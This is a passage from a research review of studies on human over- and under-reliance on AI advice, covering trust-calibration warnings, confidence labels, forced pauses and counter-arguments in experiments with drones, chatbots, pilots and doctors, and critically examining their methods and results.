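None of the suggestions contained deliberate errors, so using them was not over-reliance. Welzel and Vincent call this adoption and stress that it may be harmless or even helpful. The baseline is also hard to reproduce outside an experiment, because users write their own prompts and there is rarely a group doing the same task unaided.

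Welzel and Vincent also built an editor with a sidebar of bars that showed how similar people's writing was to the AI's text as they wrote. Four students tried it. One worked to bring the bars down, while another decided, "I could rely more on it". Both reactions make sense, because the bars showed how much of the AI's text a student had used without indicating how much use would be wise.

### Taking the AI away

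Testing people without the AI shows more directly what they can do alone. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 111 people play an Othello endgame with a chatbot's help, then two similar endgames without it. Language models classified each message to the chatbot by its purpose.

People who more often explained their own thinking to the chatbot did better later without it (a correlation of 0.36). Those who more often asked it for the solution scored better while the chatbot was available (0.375) but worse later without it (−0.22).

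That reversal shows why a conversation log is hard to interpret. The researchers had given the chatbot the best next move, so asking for it was a good way to win. Taking correct advice is not over-reliance if the only aim is to win. It may be a poor choice for someone who wants to learn to play, but both players would send the same message, "What should I do now?"

It is also unclear whether asking for solutions did any harm. Li and colleagues compared these players with 100 others who never had the chatbot and found no significant difference in the unaided games. But players who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages finished with about 1.8 more discs per game than those who had no chatbot. They may simply have been more engaged, although the researchers found no link between explaining their thinking and skill measured beforehand. The method also produces its evidence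 only after the assisted task is over, which is too late for a real-time cue.

### How often do people question an answer?

In experiments, researchers tell participants what to do and often how long they have. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines everyday use, analysing 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each. The conversations came from one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of chats that users had agreed to contribute.

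A language model labeled a reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation (such as "Are you sure?"), "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on without doing either. Of the 368,644 replies to a verifiable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" and "challenging" labels, but the researchers did not measure how many such replies the model missed.

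The remaining 71.3% were not necessarily careless. The answers may have been right, or the users may have checked them elsewhere, and chat logs would not show either. A system that gave a cue after every unquestioned answer would interrupt most exchanges without evidence that anything was wrong.

Questioning the chatbot doesn't prove that a user has checked a claim well either, because the confirmation comes from the same system that made the claim. The survival-quiz chatbot, for example, defended its planted errors. Often the answer gives the user little else to inspect. Biswas and Lin found that about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

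Predictions of when users would let an answer pass were weak. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on features of the answer, such as expressions of doubt or links, scored 0.551. Predictions based on the topic and purpose of the opening message, together with the position in the conversation, scored 0.592.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that gap reflected differences between conversations. A user's behavior over many turns would therefore be more informative to a system than a single reply.

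Users may also scrutinize a chatbot's work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares conversations in which its chatbot Claude makes an "artifact", such as a document or a piece of code, with those in which it doesn't. When Claude made an artifact, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. That could be a sign of over-reliance, but users may also be checking the work outside the conversation, by running the code or correcting the document after downloading it.

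### CRiDiT, a chatbot that measures the gap

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates users' trust during the conversation and warns them when it seems misplaced. Fifteen people used the chatbot, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks, over a total of 144 steps. Each step consisted of one prompt, the chatbot's answer and the user's rating of that answer.

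The system keeps two scores between 0 and 1, the first of which estimates the user's trust. After each answer, the user accepts or rejects it and gives four ratings, including how reliable and predictable the answer seems. The decision counts for about 85% of the trust score, and the ratings count for the rest. Chatbots don't normally have an accept button, so Ding and colleagues added one, but having to use it after every answer would be a burden in everyday chat.

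The second score estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that leaves some of the weight undecided. The score is the weight of evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy plus half the undecided weight. At the start of each session, 0.85 of the weight was in the chatbot's favour and 0.15 was undecided, so the score was 0.85 + 0.15 / 2 = 0.925. Flaws lower the score and corrections raise it.

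The system then subtracts one score from the other:

gap = user's trust − chatbot's trustworthiness

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system classes the user as over-trusting and displays the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If the gap is equally far below zero, it classes the user as under-trusting and displays a message that the system generally performs well. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring tasks.

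During the sessions, a hidden researcher could also change the instructions to the chatbot, either to plant a flaw or to make it correct or explain an answer. Part of one legal session went like this:

| Step | What happened | Trust | Trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session began | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 4 | User's trust rose after an earlier flaw | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
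| 5 | Researcher planted a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | User's trust fell | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrected an answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

The largest gap between the trust and trustworthiness scores, at step 5, arose partly because the system updated them at different times. It lowered the trustworthiness score before the user saw the flawed answer, but updated the trust score only after the user rated that answer. For one step, it therefore classed the user as over-trusting before they had a chance to react.

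### What moved, and what didn't

Across all the sessions, users' trust scores did not change after 16 of the 25 drops in the chatbot's quality, and they sometimes rose after the others. Users may have missed the flaws or thought them unimportant.

The warning seemed to make little difference to trust. When it appeared without any change to the chatbot's instructions, trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps, compared with 19 of 29 steps that the system classed as well calibrated, where it was designed to show no warning. But an unchanged score doesn't prove that people ignored the warning, because someone who checked the answer as advised and found it sound would have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

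Corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the trustworthiness score in all 6 over-trust cases. But every correction automatically raised that score, which narrows the gap even if the user's trust stays the same. In 3 of the 6 cases, the user's trust also rose. The corrections may have given people better answers, but the narrower gap is not evidence that people became more careful. Explanations that added information without correcting anything did not raise the score automatically, and they narrowed the gap in only 1 of 4 over-trust cases.

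The starting values were also a problem. The 0.925 was the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, while the users' starting trust came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust". Both values lie between 0 and 1, but they measure different things, so the difference between them is not a valid measure of under-trust.

The thresholds did not work as planned either. At the chosen settings, the system would have called for action on 103 of the 144 steps. Ding and colleagues had made it most sensitive for legal tasks because they considered the risk highest there. But legal tasks had the lowest rate of calls for action, 64% compared with 82% for financial tasks, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller.

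CRiDiT also relied on researchers to mark each flaw or improvement in the chatbot's answers by hand and decide how serious it was, so the study could not test whether a system can spot bad answers by itself. The study was not designed to show cause and effect. The researchers chose when to intervene, and 8 of their 21 corrections and explanations came within two steps of a fall in the user's trust, which might have recovered anyway. Ding and colleagues present the work as a test of the design, and plan to automate the marking and randomise the interventions in the next version.

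## Do simple alerts change what people do, and do results improve?

Simple alerts can change what people do, but there is less evidence that results improve. In Okamura and Yamada's first drone experiment, published in February 2020, people who got a one-sentence warning did 63% of their inspections by hand after the AI became unreliable, compared with 22% for people who got no warning. The warned group was also more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

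### Four kinds of cue in a storm

Participants flew a simulated drone over a road. At each checkpoint they chose whether to look for potholes themselves or leave the inspection to the drone. The instructions gave an average success rate of 75% for manual inspection and described the automatic inspection as very reliable, though its reliability could vary with the weather.

Participants went through three practice checkpoints, then six in good weather, where the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm darkened the screen and the drone's success rate fell to 50%. Everyone could see this drop on a gauge in the corner.

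One randomly chosen group had only the gauge. The other four also got a cue whenever the detection rule flagged over-reliance, just after they pressed the "Auto" button. The cue was a red warning triangle, a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people and analyzed only the 116 who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The other 78 accidentally flew too far from the route. The storm figures below cover the last six of the 15 checkpoints.

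| Cue | People | By hand, good weather | By hand, storm | Sensitivity (d′), storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Sentence | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

When Okamura and Yamada compared the groups during the storm, only the group given the sentence did significantly more inspections by hand than the group without cues. The group given the triangle did 37% by hand, against 22% without a cue, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All four groups with cues did significantly more inspections by hand in the storm than in good weather, and the group without cues did not, but this doesn't show that each cue worked better than no cue.

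Many people kept pressing "Auto" after several cues. At the fifteenth checkpoint, 7% of the sentence group still triggered a cue, compared with 50% to 63% in the other three groups. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the thunder and the drone's noise may have masked the tone. They also think the sentence worked best because it mentioned the user's choice, while the other cues were only general warnings.

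### Sensitivity improved, but did accuracy?

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person and the drone together told roads with potholes from roads without them. The formula is

*d′* = *z*(share of potholes found) − *z*(share of clear roads wrongly reported),

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who finds 80% of the potholes and wrongly reports 20% of the clear roads scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. Someone who reports potholes just as often on clear roads as on damaged ones scores 0.

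Accuracy can be misleading here because only about 30% of the images contained potholes. A person who always answered "no pothole" would be right about 70% of the time, almost as often as the sentence group.

The sentence group's sensitivity was significantly higher than that of the group without cues (adjusted *p* = 0.04). A test across all five groups found no significant difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.18). Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point accuracy gap between the sentence group and the group without cues is about 1 to 23 points. This range probably overstates the sentence's effect, because the sentence did best of the four cues, and the best of several results is often partly due to luck.

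The sensitivity result is not very reliable either. Each person made only six inspections in this part of the storm, with about two potholes among them, so missing one would halve the share they found.

### Where the extra correct answers came from

Simple arithmetic can show how the sentence might have raised accuracy. In the storm, people were right in 86% of their own inspections and the drone was right in 50%. If a person does a share *m* of the inspections by hand, the expected accuracy is

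0.86*m* + 0.50(1 − *m*).

With 63% by hand, the formula gives an accuracy of 73%, compared with the observed 72%. With 22% by hand, it gives 58%, compared with the observed 60%. The formula is also within two points of the observed accuracy for the other three groups.

This suggests that the cues helped by moving inspections from the drone to the person, with no sign that they made people look more carefully. Some match is expected because the 86% comes from the same inspections. But the match would have been less close if the people who switched after a cue had been much poorer inspectors than those who switched unprompted.

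The size of the benefit depended on the conditions the researchers chose. People were 36 points more accurate than the drone in the storm, so for every 100 inspections, moving 10 from the drone to the person added 3.6 correct answers. If people had been only 5 points more accurate, the sentence would have raised accuracy by about 2 points, even with the same 41-point effect on choices. Even with the favourable 36-point gap, the group given the sentence fell well short of the 86% accuracy that people could have expected from doing every inspection by hand.

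### Cues in both directions

A cue should also be able to prompt people to return to the AI when it becomes reliable again. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* with a second drone experiment, which all 70 participants completed. The only cue was the sentence, which now appeared for under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. For half of the groups it went from good to bad to good, and for the others from bad to good to bad. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad.

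| Weather | Cue | People | By hand in each period | Sensitivity (d′) in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 17 | 23%, 28%, 26% | 1.67, 1.02, 1.74 |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 18 | 19%, 50%, 22% | 1.46, 1.29, 1.80 |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 21 | 46%, 32%, 63% | 0.53, 1.39, 0.67 |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 14 | 45%, 22%, 71% | 0.88, 1.47, 0.73 |

Both groups with cues changed their choices significantly each time the weather changed. When the weather started out good, people without cues barely changed their choices when the storm came. When it started out bad, they adjusted significantly only to the second change. Okamura and Yamada think that 16 tasks may have been enough for this group to learn how the drone behaved. The cue may have sped up learning that would have happened anyway.

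All of these results compare a group with itself. Okamura and Yamada did not report tests between the groups with and without cues, but the standard errors allow a rough check. In the middle storm, the share of inspections done by hand was 22 percentage points higher among people with cues, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 44. In the middle spell of good weather, it was 10 points lower, but the interval runs from 33 points lower to 13 points higher. So the experiment gives some evidence that the cue reduces over-reliance, but very little that it reduces under-reliance.

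The evidence on performance is even weaker. Okamura and Yamada argue that cues made performance more robust, because the storm significantly reduced sensitivity in the group without cues but not in the group with them. But the group with cues started lower (1.46 against 1.67), so its sensitivity had less room to drop. During the storm, the groups differed by 0.27, which could be due to chance. Okamura's thesis gives figures of 1.25 and 1.12 for the same period, a difference of only 0.13.

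Okamura and Yamada did not report accuracy for this experiment, but it can be estimated from the success rates of the 32 people who had inspected the images without the AI (79% in bad weather and 83% in good). At those rates, the change in choices during the middle storm would have raised accuracy by about 6 points. Correcting under-reliance could hardly have improved results, because the drone was only slightly better than the people in good weather. Moving another 10% of inspections to it then would have raised accuracy by only half a point.

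### Steering instead of choosing

In a third test in Okamura's thesis, 32 people guided a drone along a 10-kilometre course and could take over from the autopilot at any moment. Under-reliance was the bigger problem this time. People without cues steered by hand for 67% of the first stretch, although the weather was good and the autopilot was better than most of them. In a questionnaire, 40% of participants said they took over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course.

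With cues, the share of manual steering was 51% in good weather, 74% in the storm and 48% when the weather cleared. People with cues strayed an average of 2.39 metres from the centre of the course, compared with 3.51 metres for those without. The autopilot alone strayed 2.72 metres, and a separate group steering entirely by hand strayed 3.06 metres.

On these averages, people who switched freely without cues did worse than either the autopilot or people alone, while those who got cues did better than both. But the difference between the groups with and without cues just missed significance (adjusted *p* = 0.06), and the groups had only 15 and 17 people.

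### What the drone experiments leave open

The pothole experiments do not show that the timing of the cue mattered. In the storm, the detection rule treated every participant as better than the drone, so the cue amounted to advice to inspect by hand in bad weather. A single message when the storm began or a permanent notice beside the "Auto" button could have given the same advice, but no group got either. Every group had the gauge, and the groups with cues also got some extra advice.

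Another concern is that the first experiment lost 78 people. If the five groups began with about 39 people each, roughly a quarter of the sentence group and more than half of the triangle group dropped out. The difference could be due to chance, since the cues came late in the flight and people dropped out for flying off the route. But the people who remained in each group may not have been comparable.

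People may also have obeyed the sentence without thinking again about the drone. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) tested similar messages in an online search-and-rescue game. After each of ten rounds, participants decided whether to accept a robot's findings before seeing its score. In one version the robot did well in every round, but from the third round on, participants saw warnings that it would have trouble identifying targets. The number who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13 after the first warning. In another version the robot did badly in every round, and participants saw messages with an apology and a promise of improvement. The number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18.

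Within two rounds, people were ignoring both kinds of message. These preliminary results from small groups suggest that a message can shift reliance in either direction, whether or not the shift is justified. A rise in manual inspections after a warning therefore doesn't prove that people understand the AI better.

Obeying advice does no harm while the advice is good, as it was for the average participant in the drone experiments. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots sometimes received wrong advice. They flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with no aid, with a display of the aircraft's status, or with a display of what to do. Accurate information helped, but inaccurate information made performance worse than having no aid, especially when the display gave commands.

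For a related reason, Okamura worded the steering test's cue indirectly, hoping people would reconsider their choice and not just follow the cue.

### Tests with doctors and language models

Tests outside the drone simulator have had mixed results. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried a trust-calibration procedure with physicians who diagnosed 20 cases from medical histories taken by an AI, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. This task left less room to benefit than the simulated storm did, because a doctor who doubts an AI's suggestion still has to find the right diagnosis.

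With language models, a plain notice has sometimes worked as well as more elaborate measures. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of changing how people used a model's advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Only a disclaimer that stayed on the screen significantly improved appropriate reliance, reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. Highlighting uncertain parts of the answer helped people resist bad advice but also seemed to make them use less of the good advice.

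That result is evidence against the idea that a cue must be adaptive to work. A fixed disclaimer also needs no detector and can't be badly timed. But in the study's other task, no method improved appropriate reliance. CRiDiT, the chatbot that tracked users' trust, gave an adaptive warning with a similar message, and it seemed to make little difference to trust. Neither the wording nor the timing of a simple warning seems to guarantee that it will work.

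### Why did the gauge fail when other displays helped?

Before the drone experiments, the best evidence for always-on displays came from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an AI that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the system was overall, and half also saw its current confidence, which changed with conditions.

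The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, an outcome that matters in itself, unlike those measured in the drone experiments. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they were better at judging the system's accuracy.

Several differences might explain why the pilots used their display and the drone users ignored theirs. The pilots were experts who would have known what to do with a low reading. They could also see whether their response to the ice was working, while the drone users never learned the right answers. The pilots had 28 approaches to learn what the display meant. In the first drone experiment, the gauge changed only once, and the results cover only the first nine checkpoints after that. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people might have responded to the gauge if the experiment had lasted longer.

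The instructions may have made the gauge easier to dismiss. According to Okamura's thesis, people who began the second experiment in good weather read that the automatic inspection was "almost perfect, close to 100%". They then had to give up that belief because of a small gauge in the corner of a dark, noisy screen.

Figures for an AI's overall reliability seem even easier to ignore. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and only 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, even though they knew it had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If the AI did about as well on these questions, they could have gained far more by accepting every answer.

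### Confidence beside each answer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first answer to the final one when the labels were well calibrated, and by 2 points when they were miscalibrated.

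"Well calibrated" here meant that the AI was either right and highly confident or wrong and barely confident, so people could effectively tell from the label whether to accept the answer. This is stricter than the usual meaning, under which a calibrated system that is 80% confident is still wrong one time in five. The well-calibrated and miscalibrated labels also came with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles.

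The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show that adding them improves results. Of the 15 answers labeled high or low confidence, the label correctly indicated whether to trust the answer for 8 and was misleading for 7. The labels were therefore almost useless overall, but people still tended to follow them, accepting answers labeled high confidence and dismissing those labeled low confidence.

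Smaller errors in calibration also matter. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| AI's average confidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
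|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | not compared | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | not compared | 7.2 points |

Fewer than 30% of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence scores were too high or too low, and gave feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. Those with an overconfident AI accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their results did not significantly improve.

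### When accurate confidence is not enough

Even accurate confidence scores help only if people have something better to do when the score is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones, as the designers would have wanted. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. In the drone's storm, by contrast, people were much better than the AI, so the gauge would have been very useful, but they didn't act on it.

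This may help explain why studies of confidence scores disagree. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that confidence levels significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's performance, while explanations did not. But *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites one study in which people did better with scores skewed away from the truth, and another in which scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

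One theoretical explanation is that a confidence score must account for what the person already knows. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and 70 are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. In 50 of these cases the person is sure of a different answer, and the AI is right in 25. In the other 50 the person has no idea, and the AI is right in 45. The AI is right 50% of the time when the person is sure of a different answer and 90% of the time when the person has no idea, but the person sees 70% in both cases. A more useful score would be accurate at each level of the person's own confidence.

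If information helps in some cases and hurts in others, a system could show it only where it is likely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, developed a method for learning when to do so. For each kind of case, the system estimates how often people go wrong without the information and how often they go wrong with it:

value of information = error rate without it − error rate with it

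If showing an AI's prediction cuts errors from 30% to 20%, its value is 10 percentage points and the system shows it. If showing it raises errors from 10% to 15%, its value is −5 points and the system withholds it. An always-on display would show the prediction in both cases, so the harm in one would offset part of the benefit in the other. When the system can show information only a limited number of times, it chooses the cases with the highest values.

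On benchmark data, this selective approach did better than always or never showing the information. This result supports the general case for adaptive cues more directly than the drone experiments do, because the information stayed the same and only the decision to show it varied. However, the method estimates the information's value for an average person, so it can't identify when a particular user needs help.

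Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two user studies to compare letting the system decide when to show an AI's prediction with letting people decide when to ask for one. Letting the system decide led to better results in some tasks but not in others. One likely reason is that people followed the predictions less often when they appeared automatically than when they had asked for them.

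## Which works better: a warning, a reason or a pause?

Reasons have the best evidence so far, although nobody seems to have tested a warning, a reason and a pause in the same experiment. In Srinivasan and Thomason's work, people who were given an argument against the AI's answer at moments of high trust accepted fewer wrong answers and made better final decisions. A ten-second pause helped too. Plain warnings have worked in some experiments and done little in others.

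Most remedies for over-reliance either push people to weigh the evidence themselves or help them understand how reliable the AI is, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A pause is meant to do the first, and a statement of the AI's error rate is meant to do the second. An argument against the AI's answer does some of both.

### Where forced pauses came from

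In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the forced pause from medicine, where it is one of several techniques, called cognitive forcing, that interrupt a quick judgement so that the person has to think. Others include checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis.

Buçinca and her co-authors suspected that AI explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance because people rarely study each one. People form a general impression of the AI's ability, and an explanation may improve that impression just by being there.

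In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its advice and explanation appeared at once. There were also three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the advice appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** the person chose, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
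- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient when the AI had picked the wrong one.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Made a different mistake | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation at once | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 26% | 27% |
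| No AI | not applicable | not reported | 49% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The forcing designs also didn't improve overall results. People using them chose the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the advice at once. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points when the AI was right.

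The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that a wait works better than a button. People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers (ingredient and replacement) rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it and from 3% to 6% among those who don't, though the smaller rise could be chance. But on the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The gap may therefore have more to do with choosing a replacement, the harder half of the task, than with a general failure of forcing.

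### Thirty problems and a trust rating after each

The forcing designs applied to every question, whatever the person's state of mind. Srinivasan and Thomason instead gave cues only when someone's trust in the AI was unusually low or high.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a written case. For each problem, participants answered alone and then saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. They gave a final answer, learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

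The AI was simulated in most of the experiments, which let the researchers set its accuracy. One version was well calibrated and right 71% of the time. Another, used only for science questions, was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Without AI advice, laypeople got 67% of the questions right and doctors 74%, so the people and the AI were about equally accurate.

In a preliminary study, the higher people's trust after one problem, the more often they switched to the AI's answer on the next, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 across trust levels. People rejected correct advice most often when their trust was below 5 and accepted wrong advice most often when it was 9 or 10. The researchers therefore defined low trust as a rating below 5 and high trust as a rating above 8.

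Everyone in these experiments, including the groups without cues, had to wait ten seconds and then give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Both steps resemble the forcing designs from 2021, so any benefit from the cues was in addition to any effect of these steps.

### Reasons for and against the AI's answer

In the first experiment, people whose trust was low saw a supporting reason, which was three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer. In the second, people whose trust was high saw a counter-reason, which still supported the AI's answer but gave one or two grounds for doubting it. Each experiment also had a group that never saw reasons and a group that saw them on every problem.

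The ranges in the table cover three settings: science questions with each of the two versions of the AI, and diagnosis. They compare people who got reasons only at the relevant trust level with people who got none. "Combined error" is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate.

| Cue | Shown when trust was | Fall in the target error | Fall in combined error | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
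| Supporting reason | Below 5 | Under-reliance, 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Counter-reason | Above 8 | Over-reliance, 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

These results cover only cases where trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. All the improvements from counter-reasons were statistically significant, as were most of those from supporting reasons.

The fall in combined error is the more important result. The researchers had asked GPT-4o, a language model, for a convincing case for every option, so the simulated AI's wrong answers also came with persuasive arguments. These could easily have made people accept more wrong answers, but people with low trust became better at deciding when to follow the AI.

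Counter-reasons had the opposite problem, since they also cast doubt on correct answers. In one question, the AI correctly said that water dissolves salts well because it is strongly polar. The counter-reason suggested that a low pH might also help some salts dissolve. Someone who knows a little chemistry would see that this objection is weak. Counter-reasons may help by letting people see how good the best objection is, but the experiment did not test this.

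A rough calculation suggests that scepticism alone doesn't explain the gains in the table. If the well-calibrated AI and the laypeople made their mistakes independently, the AI would be right in about 55% of their disagreements, so rejecting more of its advice at random would lower accuracy slightly. In the other two settings, people were a few points more accurate than the AI, and random scepticism would raise accuracy by perhaps a point or two, much less than the actual gains.

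### Reasons on every problem

Reasons were less useful when people saw them on every problem. Showing supporting reasons every time made doctors less accurate. On science questions with the well-calibrated AI, it also increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect these people had seen so many misleading arguments that they stopped believing any.

Showing people counter-reasons constantly helped less than showing them occasionally. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-reasons than with none.

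Unlike the drone experiments, these compared occasional messages with constant ones, so they are better evidence for adaptive cues. But the researchers reported significance tests only against the groups without cues, so the evidence that reasons help is stronger than the evidence that occasional reasons work better than constant ones.

A third experiment used both cues on science questions and diagnosis, with the well-calibrated AI. People saw supporting reasons when their trust was low and counter-reasons when it was high. They had the highest accuracy of any group in the experiment and, counting all their disagreements with the AI, the lowest combined error. Neither cue seemed to weaken the other.

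### A pause that helped and a delay that did not

The fourth experiment used only science questions and tested delays without reasons. When trust was high, people saw the AI's answer with a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. This reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

When trust was low, people saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared. The message was false because the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The researchers hoped it would make the advice seem more trustworthy, but it did little to improve reliance or accuracy.

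What people could do while they waited may explain the difference. During the forced pause, they could compare the AI's answer with their own. During the "thinking" message, they had already answered and had nothing new to look at. In the 2021 experiment, people also waited before the advice appeared, but they had not yet committed to an answer and could use the time to work one out.

The two delays also had different purposes. A pause may be enough to make someone notice a mistake in advice they were about to accept, but it gives a person who distrusts the AI no new reason to believe it.

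### The same cues with a real language model

In the fifth experiment, 30 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and saw cues that depended on their trust. Another 30 used the same model without cues.

The system asked the model each question ten times and used the most common answer as its advice. If seven of the ten attempts agreed, it showed 70% confidence. When a person's trust was low, the system also showed the reasoning from one of the attempts that agreed. When it was high, the system showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, there was no opposing reasoning to show, so a highly trusting person saw no objection.

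| Trust | Measure | No cues | Adaptive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 or above 8 | Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Combined error | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The gain of 9.4 percentage points applies only to problems where a person disagrees with the AI and has very low or very high trust in it. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI on 40 of 100 problems and has very low or very high trust in half of those cases. Raising accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% on these 20 problems would add about two correct answers per 100 problems. That could be worthwhile in a hospital, but it is a much smaller effect than readers might infer from the table.

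### Was it the reason, the wait or the timing?

To encourage people to read the supporting reasons, the researchers did not let them give a final answer until 15 seconds after the advice appeared. The pause that helped on its own in the fourth experiment was shorter, at ten seconds. No group waited 15 seconds without a reason, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the reason and how much from the wait. The researchers mention this wait only for supporting reasons, but they prepared the counter-reasons in a similar way and may have used it for those too.

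The wait could also explain some of the trouble with giving a reason on every problem. Fifteen seconds on each of 30 problems adds up to seven and a half minutes, and people may have stopped reading out of boredom. No group got a forced pause on every problem, so there is no evidence that pausing people only when their trust is high works better than pausing them every time.

A more serious problem is that the main comparisons use groups defined by trust, which the cues may have changed. Suppose ten people begin with low trust. With or without a cue, five of them accept correct advice 20% of the time and the other five accept it 60% of the time. If there is no cue, all ten stay at low trust and accept 40% of correct advice on average. If a cue raises the trust of the first five, only the second five remain in the low-trust group, and they accept 60%. Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice)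 at low trust then appears to fall from 60% to 40%, although nobody's decisions have changed. If the cue had raised the trust of the second five instead, under-reliance would have appeared to rise to 80%.

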